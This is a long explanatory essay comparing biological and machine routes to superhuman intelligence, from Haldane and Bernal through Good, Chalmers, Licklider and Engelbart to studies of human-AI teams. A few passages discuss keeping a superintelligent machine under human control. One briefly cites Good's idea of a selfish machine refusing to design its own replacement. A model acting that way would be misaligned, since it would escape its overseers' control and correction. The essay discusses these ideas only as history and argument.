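# Enhancing Human Minds Through Biology or Through Machines: Two Paths to Superhuman Intelligence

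## The two paths and the questions that separate them

For about a century, scientists, engineers and philosophers have proposed ways to produce minds more capable than any human mind. Some proposals would change human biology through drugs, embryo selection or gene editing. Others rely on computers, which might help people think, connect directly to their brains or become intelligent themselves. The choice matters partly for speed, since a child takes about twenty years to grow up, while a computer can copy a program in minutes. It also affects whether humans or machines become more intelligent.

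### Enhancement, superintelligence and the singularity

*Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) defines cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving "internal or external information processing systems". This includes notebooks, calculators and the World Wide Web as well as caffeine and gene therapy. An enhancement has to improve a general faculty such as memory or attention. Correcting a specific defect counts as therapy, though the paper concedes that the line between therapy and enhancement is hard to draw. An enhanced person does not have to be especially clever. Someone with a naturally poor memory might take an effective memory drug and still remember less than a neighbour in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease.

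Fitch's *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain of interest. The definition does not specify what such an intellect is made of. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says it could be either a machine or a genetically engineered biological being.

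"Technological singularity" is a looser term. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three senses. The loose sense is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and the strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers prefers a moderate sense, an intelligence explosion in which minds able to design better minds do so repeatedly. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays for and against the idea, Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012) find that all the accounts share acceleration, in which some quantity grows faster and faster, followed by discontinuity, a break in history that makes earlier expectations useless. They trace the word to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which a colleague published in 1958, and they think its appeal comes more from the comparison with black holes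 than from mathematics. On this view, people today cannot see past the arrival of greater minds, just as an outside observer cannot see past a black hole's event horizon.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good had the central idea by 1959. In a research report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that a good enough machine could go to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. The version that everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is short enough to set out in full:

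1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

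Good added a condition to the last step, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who quote him often stop just before this condition. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge included it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which The Decoder has reprinted, and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing implication of his argument.

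Step 3 is stronger than it looks, as Chalmers explains. If a machine designs better than any human, it can design something more intelligent than any machine humans could design. Since humans designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself.

The difficulties begin with step 4, which Chalmers restates as an induction. Let AI₀ be the creator (human or artificial), let AI₁ be the first system above human level, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system AIₙ can produce an AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, the series eventually reaches superintelligence, which he defines as being at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. This condition depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

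That claim might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. At a steady 10% per generation, intelligence increases a hundredfold in forty-nine generations. If each gain is half the one before, it never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow. Both processes are recursive self-improvement, but only the steady one deserves to be called an explosion. Predicting an explosion therefore requires knowing how the gains change from one generation to the next, not only that a system can improve its successor.

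Some researchers deny that "intelligence" refers to any single quantity. Chalmers thinks the argument works even if they are right. It requires only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that ability and the abilities people care about. The correlation may hold for doing science but not for wisdom or happiness.

Speed and intelligence could each explode without the other, and the argument for a speed explosion is separate. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers says that physics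 rules this out, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit.

He also allows for what he calls defeaters, which stop intelligent systems from using their abilities, whether through a disaster, a deliberate ban, or lack of interest. Good had already considered a version of the last in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger.

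The designer in this induction need not be a machine. A person with an enhanced brain might find further enhancements that ordinary people could not, and Chalmers accepts that an explosion could begin that way. The method must be "extendible", his word for a method that people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as he points out, getting better at sex does not produce genius babies. Genetic engineering might change that. Still, he expects brain tissue to limit speed and architecture, so enhancement with a biological core would be "at best a first stage".

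Good had also considered the biological route, as a fallback. He wrote in 1962 that if machines turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive development in the sciences and arts would lie with "specially bred men and women". He thought there was probably no ceiling, and that if there was one, the bred geniuses might find a way past it, in which case the biological path would lead into the technological one. In that essay he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. The missed dates suggest that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they don't weaken his inference from that machine to the next.

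### What changes, and who becomes more capable

The choice between biology and technology involves two separate questions. The first is whether an intervention changes genes and tissue or devices and software. The second is whether the gain in capability goes to a person, a person together with a machine, or a machine by itself.

| Intervention | What changes | Who becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|
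| Stimulant drug | Brain chemistry | A person |
| Embryo selection | Which embryo becomes a child | A new person, in comparison with the one who might have been born |
| Brain implant | A device joined to living tissue | A person with a machine |
| Search engine | Software outside the body | A person with a machine |
| Brain emulation | Software that reproduces one brain | Disputed: the same person, or a copy |
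| Autonomous AI | Software and the computers it runs on | A machine |

When someone takes a stimulant, the person who improves is clearly the one who took it. In trials that Bostrom and Sandberg review, the narcolepsy drug modafinil helped healthy volunteers repeat longer strings of digits, and those with lower initial scores benefited more.

In embryo selection, doctors test several embryos and implant one without editing its genes. As Bostrom and Sandberg point out, a person comes into existence with greater capacities than some other possible person would have had. Neither the parents nor the embryo becomes more intelligent, but the population does become slightly more intelligent one generation later.

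*Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) warns against fixating on biological methods of enhancement. The argument for counting only those methods is that a tool such as a search engine leaves the brain unchanged and stops helping when the connection drops. But the paper puts typical drug gains at 10 to 20% on some laboratory tests, while memory tricks can improve performance on a particular memorization task by 1,000% or more. The drug may still help a little with everything that draws on working memory, whereas the trick helps with almost nothing beyond that task. Tools are usually narrow too, and because an enhancement is required to improve core capacities, a strict reader could refuse to call some of them enhancements.

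The brain implant is the clearest case in which the two questions have different answers. It is technology, but it benefits a human being, so it doesn't fit a division between "human enhancement" and "technology". Chalmers says that in the near term everyone with an enhanced brain will count as human, but for the purposes of his argument he classes people with implants as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent one would be an AI of greater than human level. These labels cause no problem within his argument, but they mean that a forecast of "AI beyond the human level" can come true, in his vocabulary, without any independent machine.

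Emulation, a computer model detailed enough to reproduce someone's mind, is the hardest to classify. The model is entirely software. Whether the person has become more capable or has only acquired a highly capable successor depends on whether the model is conscious and whether it is the same person. Chalmers regards these as two of the hardest questions in philosophy. Copying a mind also doesn't make it more intelligent, however accurate the copy is. To get beyond the human level, somebody would have to run the emulation faster, link many copies together or modify the design.

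An argument that settles one of these questions may not settle another. If genetic methods are too slow to matter, then changing genes is a poor way to reach superhuman intelligence soon. But machines won't necessarily reach it alone, because people with implants or good software might reach it too.

### Two scenarios under one name

Eden and colleagues write that "singularity hypothesis" can refer to either of two "distinct and very different scenarios". In one, accelerating progress in computing produces software-based minds, which then improve themselves in the runaway process that Good described. In the other, enhancement technologies amplify human abilities until a posthuman race emerges. These posthumans would be descendants or successors of human beings and would have escaped the present limits of body and mind, including ageing and death.

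Eden and colleagues separate the two paths into machine and human in most cases, but they put whole brain emulation on the posthuman side, next to genetic self-improvement. Chalmers uses emulation as his leading argument that there will be artificial intelligence at all. Both placements make sense, because Eden and colleagues classify a mind by where it comes from (a human being) and Chalmers classifies it by what it runs on (a computer). A reader who applies a forecast from one of these works to the other has to check which criterion applies in each.

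It is also unclear whether the posthuman scenario is a singularity as their introduction defines it, because that definition requires acceleration as well as discontinuity. David Pearce, who co-wrote the introduction with three others, is a leading advocate of biological superintelligence. Yet his *The Biointelligence Explosion* concedes that gains passed down the generations would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. He calls that a momentous discontinuity but denies that it is a "BioSingularity", and he looks to gene enhancement in people already alive for anything faster.

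### Three ways in which human nature might have to change

Eden and colleagues say the singularity will radically change civilization, "and perhaps even human nature itself". Human nature here means the biologically rooted capacities and dispositions typical of our species, though people dispute whether there is a fixed set of them. The claim that human nature must change could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

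It could be a causal claim that superhuman intelligence will not arrive until someone has altered human beings. Good's bred geniuses would fit this claim if machines have a ceiling. If they don't, people with ordinary brains are enough to build the first machine, and the claim is false.

It could instead be a claim about survival, that unaltered people will not last in a world with superintelligent machines. Chalmers comes close to this. He sees four possible outcomes for humanity in such a world: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He favours integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, and he thinks that keeping pace with the machines would in the long run probably mean replacing the brain's biological core entirely. He rejects isolation and inferiority mostly because they are unattractive, though he also doubts that inferiority would work, given how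 much faster the machines would run. Since people could survive in either condition, his argument is better read as a case that they must change to live as the machines' equals. Survival itself depends more on what the machines value, and he warns that a system that cared about scientific progress and was neutral on human existence could not be expected to keep humans around.

Or the change in human beings might be a result of the machines' arrival. People much like those alive now would build the machines first, and human beings would be different afterwards, perhaps because the machines helped to enhance them. Accepting this does not by itself give anyone a reason to alter people in advance.

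### Who comes first

The slogans "humans first" and "technology first" are also ambiguous. They may refer to time (whom do we improve first?), control (who stays in charge?) or value (whose flourishing counts as success?). Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which puts the machine first in time but humans first in value. His proviso that the machine be docile is meant to keep humans in control as well, and in 1962 he had wanted a single such machine under the authority of the United Nations.

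Vinge's objection is only about control. In the essay that The Decoder reprints, he wrote that a machine of the kind Good describes would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Even if he is right, Good could still be right that the machine should come early, or that human welfare should be the goal.

In a gentler scenario, Chalmers imagines superintelligent machines that run everything but value human happiness above all else. He finds this less appealing than living among the machines as peers, because it threatens to diminish the significance of human lives. Enhancing humans before building superintelligent machines also guarantees little if successive enhancements eventually replace the whole brain. If the result is not conscious, he thinks, nothing that mattered to the person may have survived. He does not restrict value to humans, and he writes that switching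 off a simulated world would be a form of genocide if the AI systems inside it are conscious.

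## Haldane and Bernal in the 1920s: altering heredity or replacing the body

Decades before Good wrote about machines that design their successors, two British scientists disagreed about how people might surpass human limits. J. B. S. Haldane, a biochemist at Cambridge, expected people to improve their descendants by choosing who would become a parent. J. D. Bernal, a younger crystallographer, thought the real limitation was the body itself, whatever its heredity, and proposed keeping the brain and replacing the rest.

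### Why Haldane put biology first

Haldane's *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924) expands a paper he read to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, in February 1923. He starts from the First World War and asks whether science has released something that will destroy humanity. He also recalls the novelist Samuel Butler's fear that people will dwindle into parasites of their machines and finally lose control of the planet to them.

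Haldane doesn't expect the greatest changes to come from physics. Applied physics lets people possess more, travel more and communicate more, and the speed of light limits even that. Chemistry mostly supplies more of what people already have, except where a substance acts on the body. One of his examples is acid sodium phosphate. Haldane reports that about 7 grams raises a man's capacity for prolonged muscular work by about 20% and "probably" helps with prolonged mental work too, an early claim of cognitive enhancement, though he gives no figure for the mental effect.

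Biology is different because it changes how people live with other species and with each other. Haldane counts only about half a dozen important "biological inventions" so far, among them the domestication of animals and plants, the killing of bacteria, and contraception. He says such an invention tends to begin as a perversion and end as a ritual. For example, people who had never heard of dairying would find it indecent to drink a cow's milk, yet milking now seems natural.

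Haldane's best example of biology overturning an institution is the English landed estate. The system depended on a landowner dying at about forty and leaving the estate to a son of about twenty who had grown up on it. Now the father lives to eighty, and the son inherits at fifty after a career as a colonel or a stockbroker, too late to learn the job. Land management changed because people lived longer, though nobody had set out to reform it.

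### Ectogenesis and selected ancestors

Haldane presents his main forecast as a fictional essay on the history of biology, which a "rather stupid undergraduate" reads to his supervisor 150 years in the future. In it, two researchers produce the first child by ectogenesis, or gestation outside the body, in 1951. They take an ovary from a woman injured or killed in an aeroplane accident, keep it alive, fertilise its eggs, and after four years work out how to nourish the embryo. By the student's time, a laboratory can keep an ovary growing for up to twenty years. It yields an egg every month, and 90% of the eggs can become children. In the student's country, women now give birth to fewer than 30% of children.

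Selection becomes possible because one ovary can produce so many children. Haldane doesn't do the sum, but twelve eggs a year for twenty years, at a 90% success rate, comes to about 216. A society that relies on pregnancy needs a large share of its women as mothers, whereas one that uses ectogenesis could draw the whole next generation from a few people, as the society in Haldane's essay does. The student reports startling advances in every generation, from more first-class music to fewer convictions for theft. Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), a history of transhumanist political thought, say that Haldane's scheme would raise humanity's overall intelligence over time. That is a fair inference, but Haldane's own examples are talent and conduct.

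It is less clear how much of this Haldane endorsed, but he seems to half dread the future he forecasts. Speaking for himself, he calls ectogenesis "neither impossible nor improbable" and suggests that selective breeding might one day change a nation's character as quickly as its institutions. He imagines election posters that promise more musicians, or a prehensile tail for the voters' great-grandchildren. But he also hopes that family life will survive, wonders whether his dreams are bad ones, and says ectogenesis would be intolerable under the existing relations between classes and sexes.

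He thought there might be "equally great possibilities" outside heredity, in improving living individuals, for instance through their glands, but physiologists did not yet know what held human faculties back. Selection was the most obvious approach to a Darwinian. Selection is slow because each round takes a generation. Present-day embryo selection has the same delay, though it does not involve choosing who becomes a parent.

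### Bernal's case against heredity

Bernal took the title of *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) from the traditional enemies of the soul, which in his version are the physical environment, the body and human desire. A newspaper reviewer, in *The Man of the Future*, called the book "briskly dogmatic and provocative".

In his chapter on the body, Bernal responds to Haldane by name. He argues that healthy living and eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children, might in time realise the full potential of the species but would not alter it. Changing the germ plasm, the material of heredity, could go further and might produce as much variety as breeders have achieved in dogs and goldfish, or even new species. Yet he expects results to come slowly, and the bodies produced would still have the limits of living tissue. He adds that researchers would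 need surgery to isolate the germ plasm before they could work on it, so a surgeon might as well operate on the body directly. The point about surgery depended on the techniques of 1929, but the objection about speed applies to any method that has to wait for children to grow up.

Bernal argues that people have been extending their bodies since an ape-like ancestor first picked up a stone. Clothes and spectacles continued the process, but they remain outside the skin. He thinks the decisive step would be to put foreign objects inside living tissue.

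Bernal considers the objection that responsive machines outside an unaltered body might give people all the control they need. He concedes that the first surgically transformed people might perform worse than healthy ones, and replies only that they would still be better off than dead. They would gain an advantage only when the body's make-up becomes the limit on human development. Bernal says this must happen "sooner or later" but offers no way of telling when, and until then better tools could do as much as surgery.

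### From larva to linked minds

Bernal asks readers to take what follows as a fable. It begins with an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and has to choose between giving up his body and giving up his life. The first patient is therefore a dying man, for whom almost any continued existence is a gain. Once the operation works, it becomes the normal second half of a life:

1. **Larva.** A person begins in an ectogenetic factory of the kind Haldane predicted and spends 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, free for dancing, poetry and love.
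2. **Chrysalis.** Surgeons rebuild the person's organs and join the nerves to new senses and limbs. The patient then has to learn to use them.
3. **Mechanical life.** The brain lives in a short, rigid cylinder, and an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system supply its blood. The eyes look into an optical box that connects to telescopes, microscopes and television. This life might last three hundred or even a thousand years.
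4. **Linked brains.** If a nerve can connect to an electrical device, it can also connect to another brain, by wire or by radio. Permanent connections create a compound mind, which survives as new members replace dying ones and inherit their memories.
5. **Synthetic replacement.** Manufactured living material gradually takes over memory and reflexes, and eventually synthetic parts replace the brain cells themselves.

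Bernal's evidence for the central operation is thin. He says that someone had already kept a dog's brain alive, and he counts that as three-quarters of the way to keeping a human brain alive.

Improvement could repeat much faster under Bernal's scheme than under Haldane's. Transformed doctors would soon run the medical profession and direct the operations on others, and each transformed person would keep spare nerve connections for new organs. Transformed people could therefore improve themselves and others more than once in a lifetime, which is close to the self-improvement loop that Good later described for machines. But Bernal gives no rate of improvement, and most of the gains he describes are in perception, control and length of life. In his account, better reasoning comes mainly from linking minds together.

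Bernal is franker about the risks in a later chapter. The mind evolved together with the body, he writes, so nobody can predict what replacing one will do to the other. The change might wreck the whole organism or greatly increase its mental grasp, and he expects people to go ahead without knowing which. Sexual energy would have to go into research and art. People would switch on feelings to suit a task, though he thinks most of his contemporaries would use this power to stay more or less ecstatically happy.

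The two men differ most over what in a human being has to stay as it is:

| | Haldane | Bernal |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited ability and character | Changeable over generations | Changeable, but too slowly |
| Body | Remains flesh, with some chemical adjustment | Replaceable |
| Brain | Remains a living organ | Essential at first, later replaceable in parts |
| Death | Remains, but becomes as gentle as sleep | Avoidable, barring accidents, for a linked mind |
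| Separate self | Remains | Partly merges with others |
| Morals and family life | Open to change | Open to change, along with desire itself |

Bernal holds constant the continuity of consciousness and the wish to understand the universe. He says the new life would keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old". Neither he nor Haldane proposes to build an independent thinking machine, so in both accounts greater minds require altering human beings first.

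### The predicted split

Bernal did not expect everyone to accept this. He admitted that he felt distaste when he imagined the bodily changes, and he thought most people would feel it far more strongly. In his view, the conflict between "humanizers" and "mechanizers" might end in what he called di-morphism, in which humanity would split into one kind that developed a balanced human life and another that groped its way beyond it.

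In his last chapter, Bernal divides humanity mainly into scientists and everybody else, not simply into people who accept mechanisation and people who refuse it. He argues that earlier aristocracies never separated permanently from other people because the differences were superficial, and others copied them and caught up. An altered body would be a real barrier. The group that changed might be about 10% of the world's population: technicians, experts and people who thought like them. The others would enjoy peace and plenty while their rulers used psychology to keep them docile "under the appearance of perfect freedom". By the time they noticed that something terrifying had happened, they could no longer stop it. Bernal describes those left behind as "too stupid or too stubborn to change", so only some of them would have refused.

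Bernal sees two ways the split between mechanised and unmodified humans could end. If both kinds stayed on one planet, the mechanised humans might feel obliged "in self-defense" to reduce the numbers of the other. If the mechanised humans moved into space, the old humanity could keep the Earth, perhaps as a "human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know that anyone was observing them.

Bernal also gives reasons to doubt the split. Scientists depend on other people for labour and money, and need a constant supply of talented recruits from every part of society. Most also feel that they belong to humanity and would be shocked at the idea of abandoning it. He expects these ties to weaken as scientific institutions grow richer and more independent, especially in a future Soviet state. His estimate of "about an even chance" applies to the whole scheme of development, not only the split, and rests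 on his reading of social trends.

### The dispute over eugenic ancestry

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism" for such hopes. His 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, used it for the belief that the human species can transcend itself. The University of Fribourg dates his first use of the word to 1951. Huxley expected people to remain human as they did so, a much milder change than replacing the body with a cylinder, as Bernal had imagined.

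In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that these ideas have a darker legacy in the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that humans can do. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the site of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, gives their main claim that the values behind much of this pursuit are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. As a result, they argue, racism, classism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and the systems it produces harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of safety helps the builders evade accountability. Their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, also objects on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system as undefined as AGI for safety.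 Jaiswal (2025), a research summary with the same title, traces the argument from two waves of eugenics through transhumanism to AGI.

*Daedalus* supports part of the historical claim. Haldane ridicules the "eugenic official" as a mixture of policeman, priest and procurer, but he objects to the eugenists' method and expects their ends to be "attained in a very different manner". His student says that without ectogenesis civilisation would have collapsed because the "less desirable" had more children, a standard eugenic fear. Bell and Taillandier point out that Haldane criticised mainstream eugenicists for using obsolete biology to justify racial and class inequality. Yet in 1932 he wanted to prevent the birth of an "inevitably inefficient one per cent" and to encourage exceptional people to breed, though he later stopped supporting such encouragement.

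Haldane's scheme is eugenic if eugenics means improving a population by selecting its parents, whether or not anyone is forced to take part. His imagined countries adopt official standards for choosing ancestors but treat becoming one as an honour. Defining eugenics as state coercion, which would exclude voluntary enhancement, is therefore too narrow to cover his scheme.

Bernal fits the claim less well. He gives up heredity as the main method but still ranks people, and suggests that the superior kind might reduce the numbers of the rest. He shares Haldane's belief that a scientific elite should choose humanity's future. Bell and Taillandier call this vanguardism and find it in both socialist and liberal transhumanists. This shared belief is better evidence for the charge about centralised power than for the one about eugenics.

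Bell and Taillandier describe AGI as a long-standing transhumanist ambition and find that computing joined biology as a focus of such hopes from the early Cold War. But a shared ambition doesn't show that the pursuit of AGI descends from the ideas in these books. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on any premise about heredity, and he treated specially bred geniuses only as a fallback.

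Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* disputes a different part of the case, objecting to the treatment of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as one ideology. TESCREAL is Gebru and Torres's acronym for the seven. Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders see the assumptions behind debates in Silicon Valley, but people who share those assumptions can still want opposite things. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths. An effective altruist may also worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

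Globaia replies, in notes on the paper, that its claim is about the ideologies driving the race to build AGI, and that many people who work on AI don't know of any connection to them. This only partly answers Brennan's objection. If many builders don't know of the ideology, we can infer little about their attitudes from its origins, and the claim that eugenic prejudice persists among them needs evidence from their conduct and the systems they make.

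## Computers as thinking aids: from Licklider and Engelbart to language models

Bernal had set aside the idea that better machines outside the body might be enough. Around 1960 two American researchers, J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, made it their programme. They proposed changing computers and the way people worked with them, rather than genes, embryos or brain tissue. This approach has the advantage that a person can learn a new tool in weeks.

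### Licklider's working day

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) started from a log of his own working hours. He could find no study that timed the mental work of a scientist or engineer, so he timed his own in the spring and summer of 1957, though he knew that a sample of one was inadequate.

Licklider spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them. Once he had to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the understanding of speech, no two of which used the same measure of noise. Converting the figures took several hours, and seeing the answer took a few seconds. He noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable.

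The 85% figure implies a limit that Licklider doesn't mention. If a computer did all the preparation instantly, the other 15% would still take as long as before, so the work could go at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. To go beyond it, the machine would have to take over some of the thinking too. (A computer could also improve the choice of problems, which the sum leaves out.)

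Licklider divided the work like this:

| People | Computers |
|---|---|
| Set goals and supply the motivation | Turn hypotheses into models and test them on data |
| Ask questions and propose hypotheses | Answer questions and run simulations |
| Set criteria and judge the machine's contributions | Transform data and plot graphs |
| Deal with very unlikely situations | Evaluate simple options statistically |
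| Fill gaps where the program has no routine | Help with diagnosis and pattern recognition, in a secondary role |

This needed computers that could respond while people worked. In 1960, a commander who wanted help with a battle would have had to formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and wait another week for twenty feet of printed numbers. Licklider proposed that many users share one fast computer, and he imagined a network of "thinking centers" within ten or fifteen years.

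Licklider expected people to set the goals of the partnership "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

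He also distinguished symbiosis from the "humanly extended machine", which can look much the same. Its designers meant it to be fully automatic, but people remain in it to do what proved infeasible to automate, and they are there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

### Engelbart's trained human

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a more general scheme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the Air Force. He wanted to redesign the whole system through which a person does intellectual work, rather than treat the computer as a separate helper. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), his shorter version, defines the aim as increasing someone's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and solve it.

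Engelbart called the unit to be improved the H-LAM/T system, short for "Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained". Language includes the concepts and symbols people use to divide up the world, artifacts are physical tools from pencils to computers, and methodology covers the procedures people follow. Engelbart observed that people act on the world only through limited motor channels and learn about it through limited sensory ones. He expected large gains from reorganising what happens between sensing and acting.

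In Engelbart's framework, big tasks consist of smaller processes, which consist of smaller ones still, down to making a mark on paper. A change near the bottom can alter what is practical at the top. For instance, a machine that made it easy to rearrange old text would speed up typing and also change how people compose, because a writer could try several structures for an argument and keep the best.

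Engelbart tested the idea in reverse by tying a brick to a pencil and having someone write with it. *Augmenting Human Intellect* presents the results in a figure as an attempt to "de-augment" the individual. Nelson (1974), in *Doug Engelbart*, remembers the handwriting as dreadful. Engelbart asked his readers to imagine a civilisation whose best pencil had always been that clumsy. Its people might have brains as good as ours and still keep fewer records, write less, and end up with different ideas. The experiment shows vividly that a worse tool can hold back an unchanged brain, but not how much further a tool better than a pencil would take the same brain, which was what Engelbart needed to know.

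Engelbart's research plan had what he called a regenerative feature. The team would augment computer programmers first, because programmers with better tools could build still better ones for the next round. This is a feedback loop like the one in Good's intelligence explosion, except that people remain part of it and have to learn each new system. In 1968 his group publicly demonstrated some of the results, including the mouse, linked documents and editing on a shared screen.

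### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

Engelbart treated the person and the tools as one system because it was useful for design. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and argued that a tool can literally be part of someone's mind. If they are right, some gains that seem to belong to "a person with a machine" are the person's own.

In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and sets off too. Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what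 a stored memory does for her. They argue that if we would call a process cognitive when it happens in the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers count only some tools as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he has it with him constantly, gets information from it easily and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also accepted each entry at some time in the past, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this condition is necessary. They reject the objection that someone could take the notebook away, since sleep or drink can also take away the use of a brain for a while.

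The main objection comes from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who accuse defenders of the extended mind of confusing what a mind is connected to with what it is made of. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a long calculation, but that doesn't mean the pencil thinks. They add that thoughts, unlike marks in a notebook, don't get their meaning from convention. Robert Rupert makes a related objection from psychology, that human memory has features notebooks lack. For example, people remember words better when they have produced the words themselves.

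Clark replies that only the broad role of storing information and guiding action matters. The dispute is therefore about how closely something must resemble human memory to count as memory, and I don't see how an experiment could settle that. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, his case is a weak precedent for language models. His notebook contains what he put there, whereas a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more, gives people claims they have never examined. Trusting those claims automatically can easily lead to false beliefs.

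### What became of the chess teams

Chess was an early test of whether a person and a machine together beat either one alone. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who then promoted "advanced chess", in which both players consult computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he recalled beating Veselin Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games but only drawing 3–3 a month later, when both used computers, which cancelled his advantage in calculation.

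An online "freestyle" chess tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a specialised chess machine, but two American amateurs with three computers won the event. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer on its own and strong players with a worse process. His conclusion rests on one tournament, but it is very close to Engelbart's view that methods and training matter as much as the artifact.

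The advantage shrank as the engines improved. Leading engines are now rated roughly 800 points above the best human players. Under the standard rating formula, that gap gives the stronger side an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻²) per game, or about 99 points from 100 games. The comparison is rough because engines and people mostly play in separate pools. In top correspondence chess, where players may use engines, most games are now draws.

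A human partner stops helping when overruling the engine loses as much as it gains. Suppose the person overrules the engine in *n* positions where a right choice gains as much as a wrong one loses, and is right in a share *p* of them. The net gain is proportional to *n*(2*p* − 1), which is positive only if *p* is above one half. As engines improve, their mistakes become rarer and harder for a person to recognise, so *p* falls. Eventually the best policy is to accept every move, and the human adds nothing to the play. This is the end of symbiosis that Licklider foresaw, though here it applies only to one closed game with fixed rules.

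### People and AI on other tasks

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for the same pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

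People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. But the combination did 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. So although AI usually helped people, using only the stronger of the two would on average have given better results.

The results depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. Adding the AI brought a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, but adding people brought a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified birds from pictures with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

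Combinations performed worse on decision tasks, by 0.27. They performed better on tasks that involved creating something, by 0.19, but that estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from such tasks. Most of the experiments also predate the wide use of language models. In many of them, people could do little more than see the AI's suggestion and choose, whereas Licklider had in mind something closer to a conversation with a colleague.

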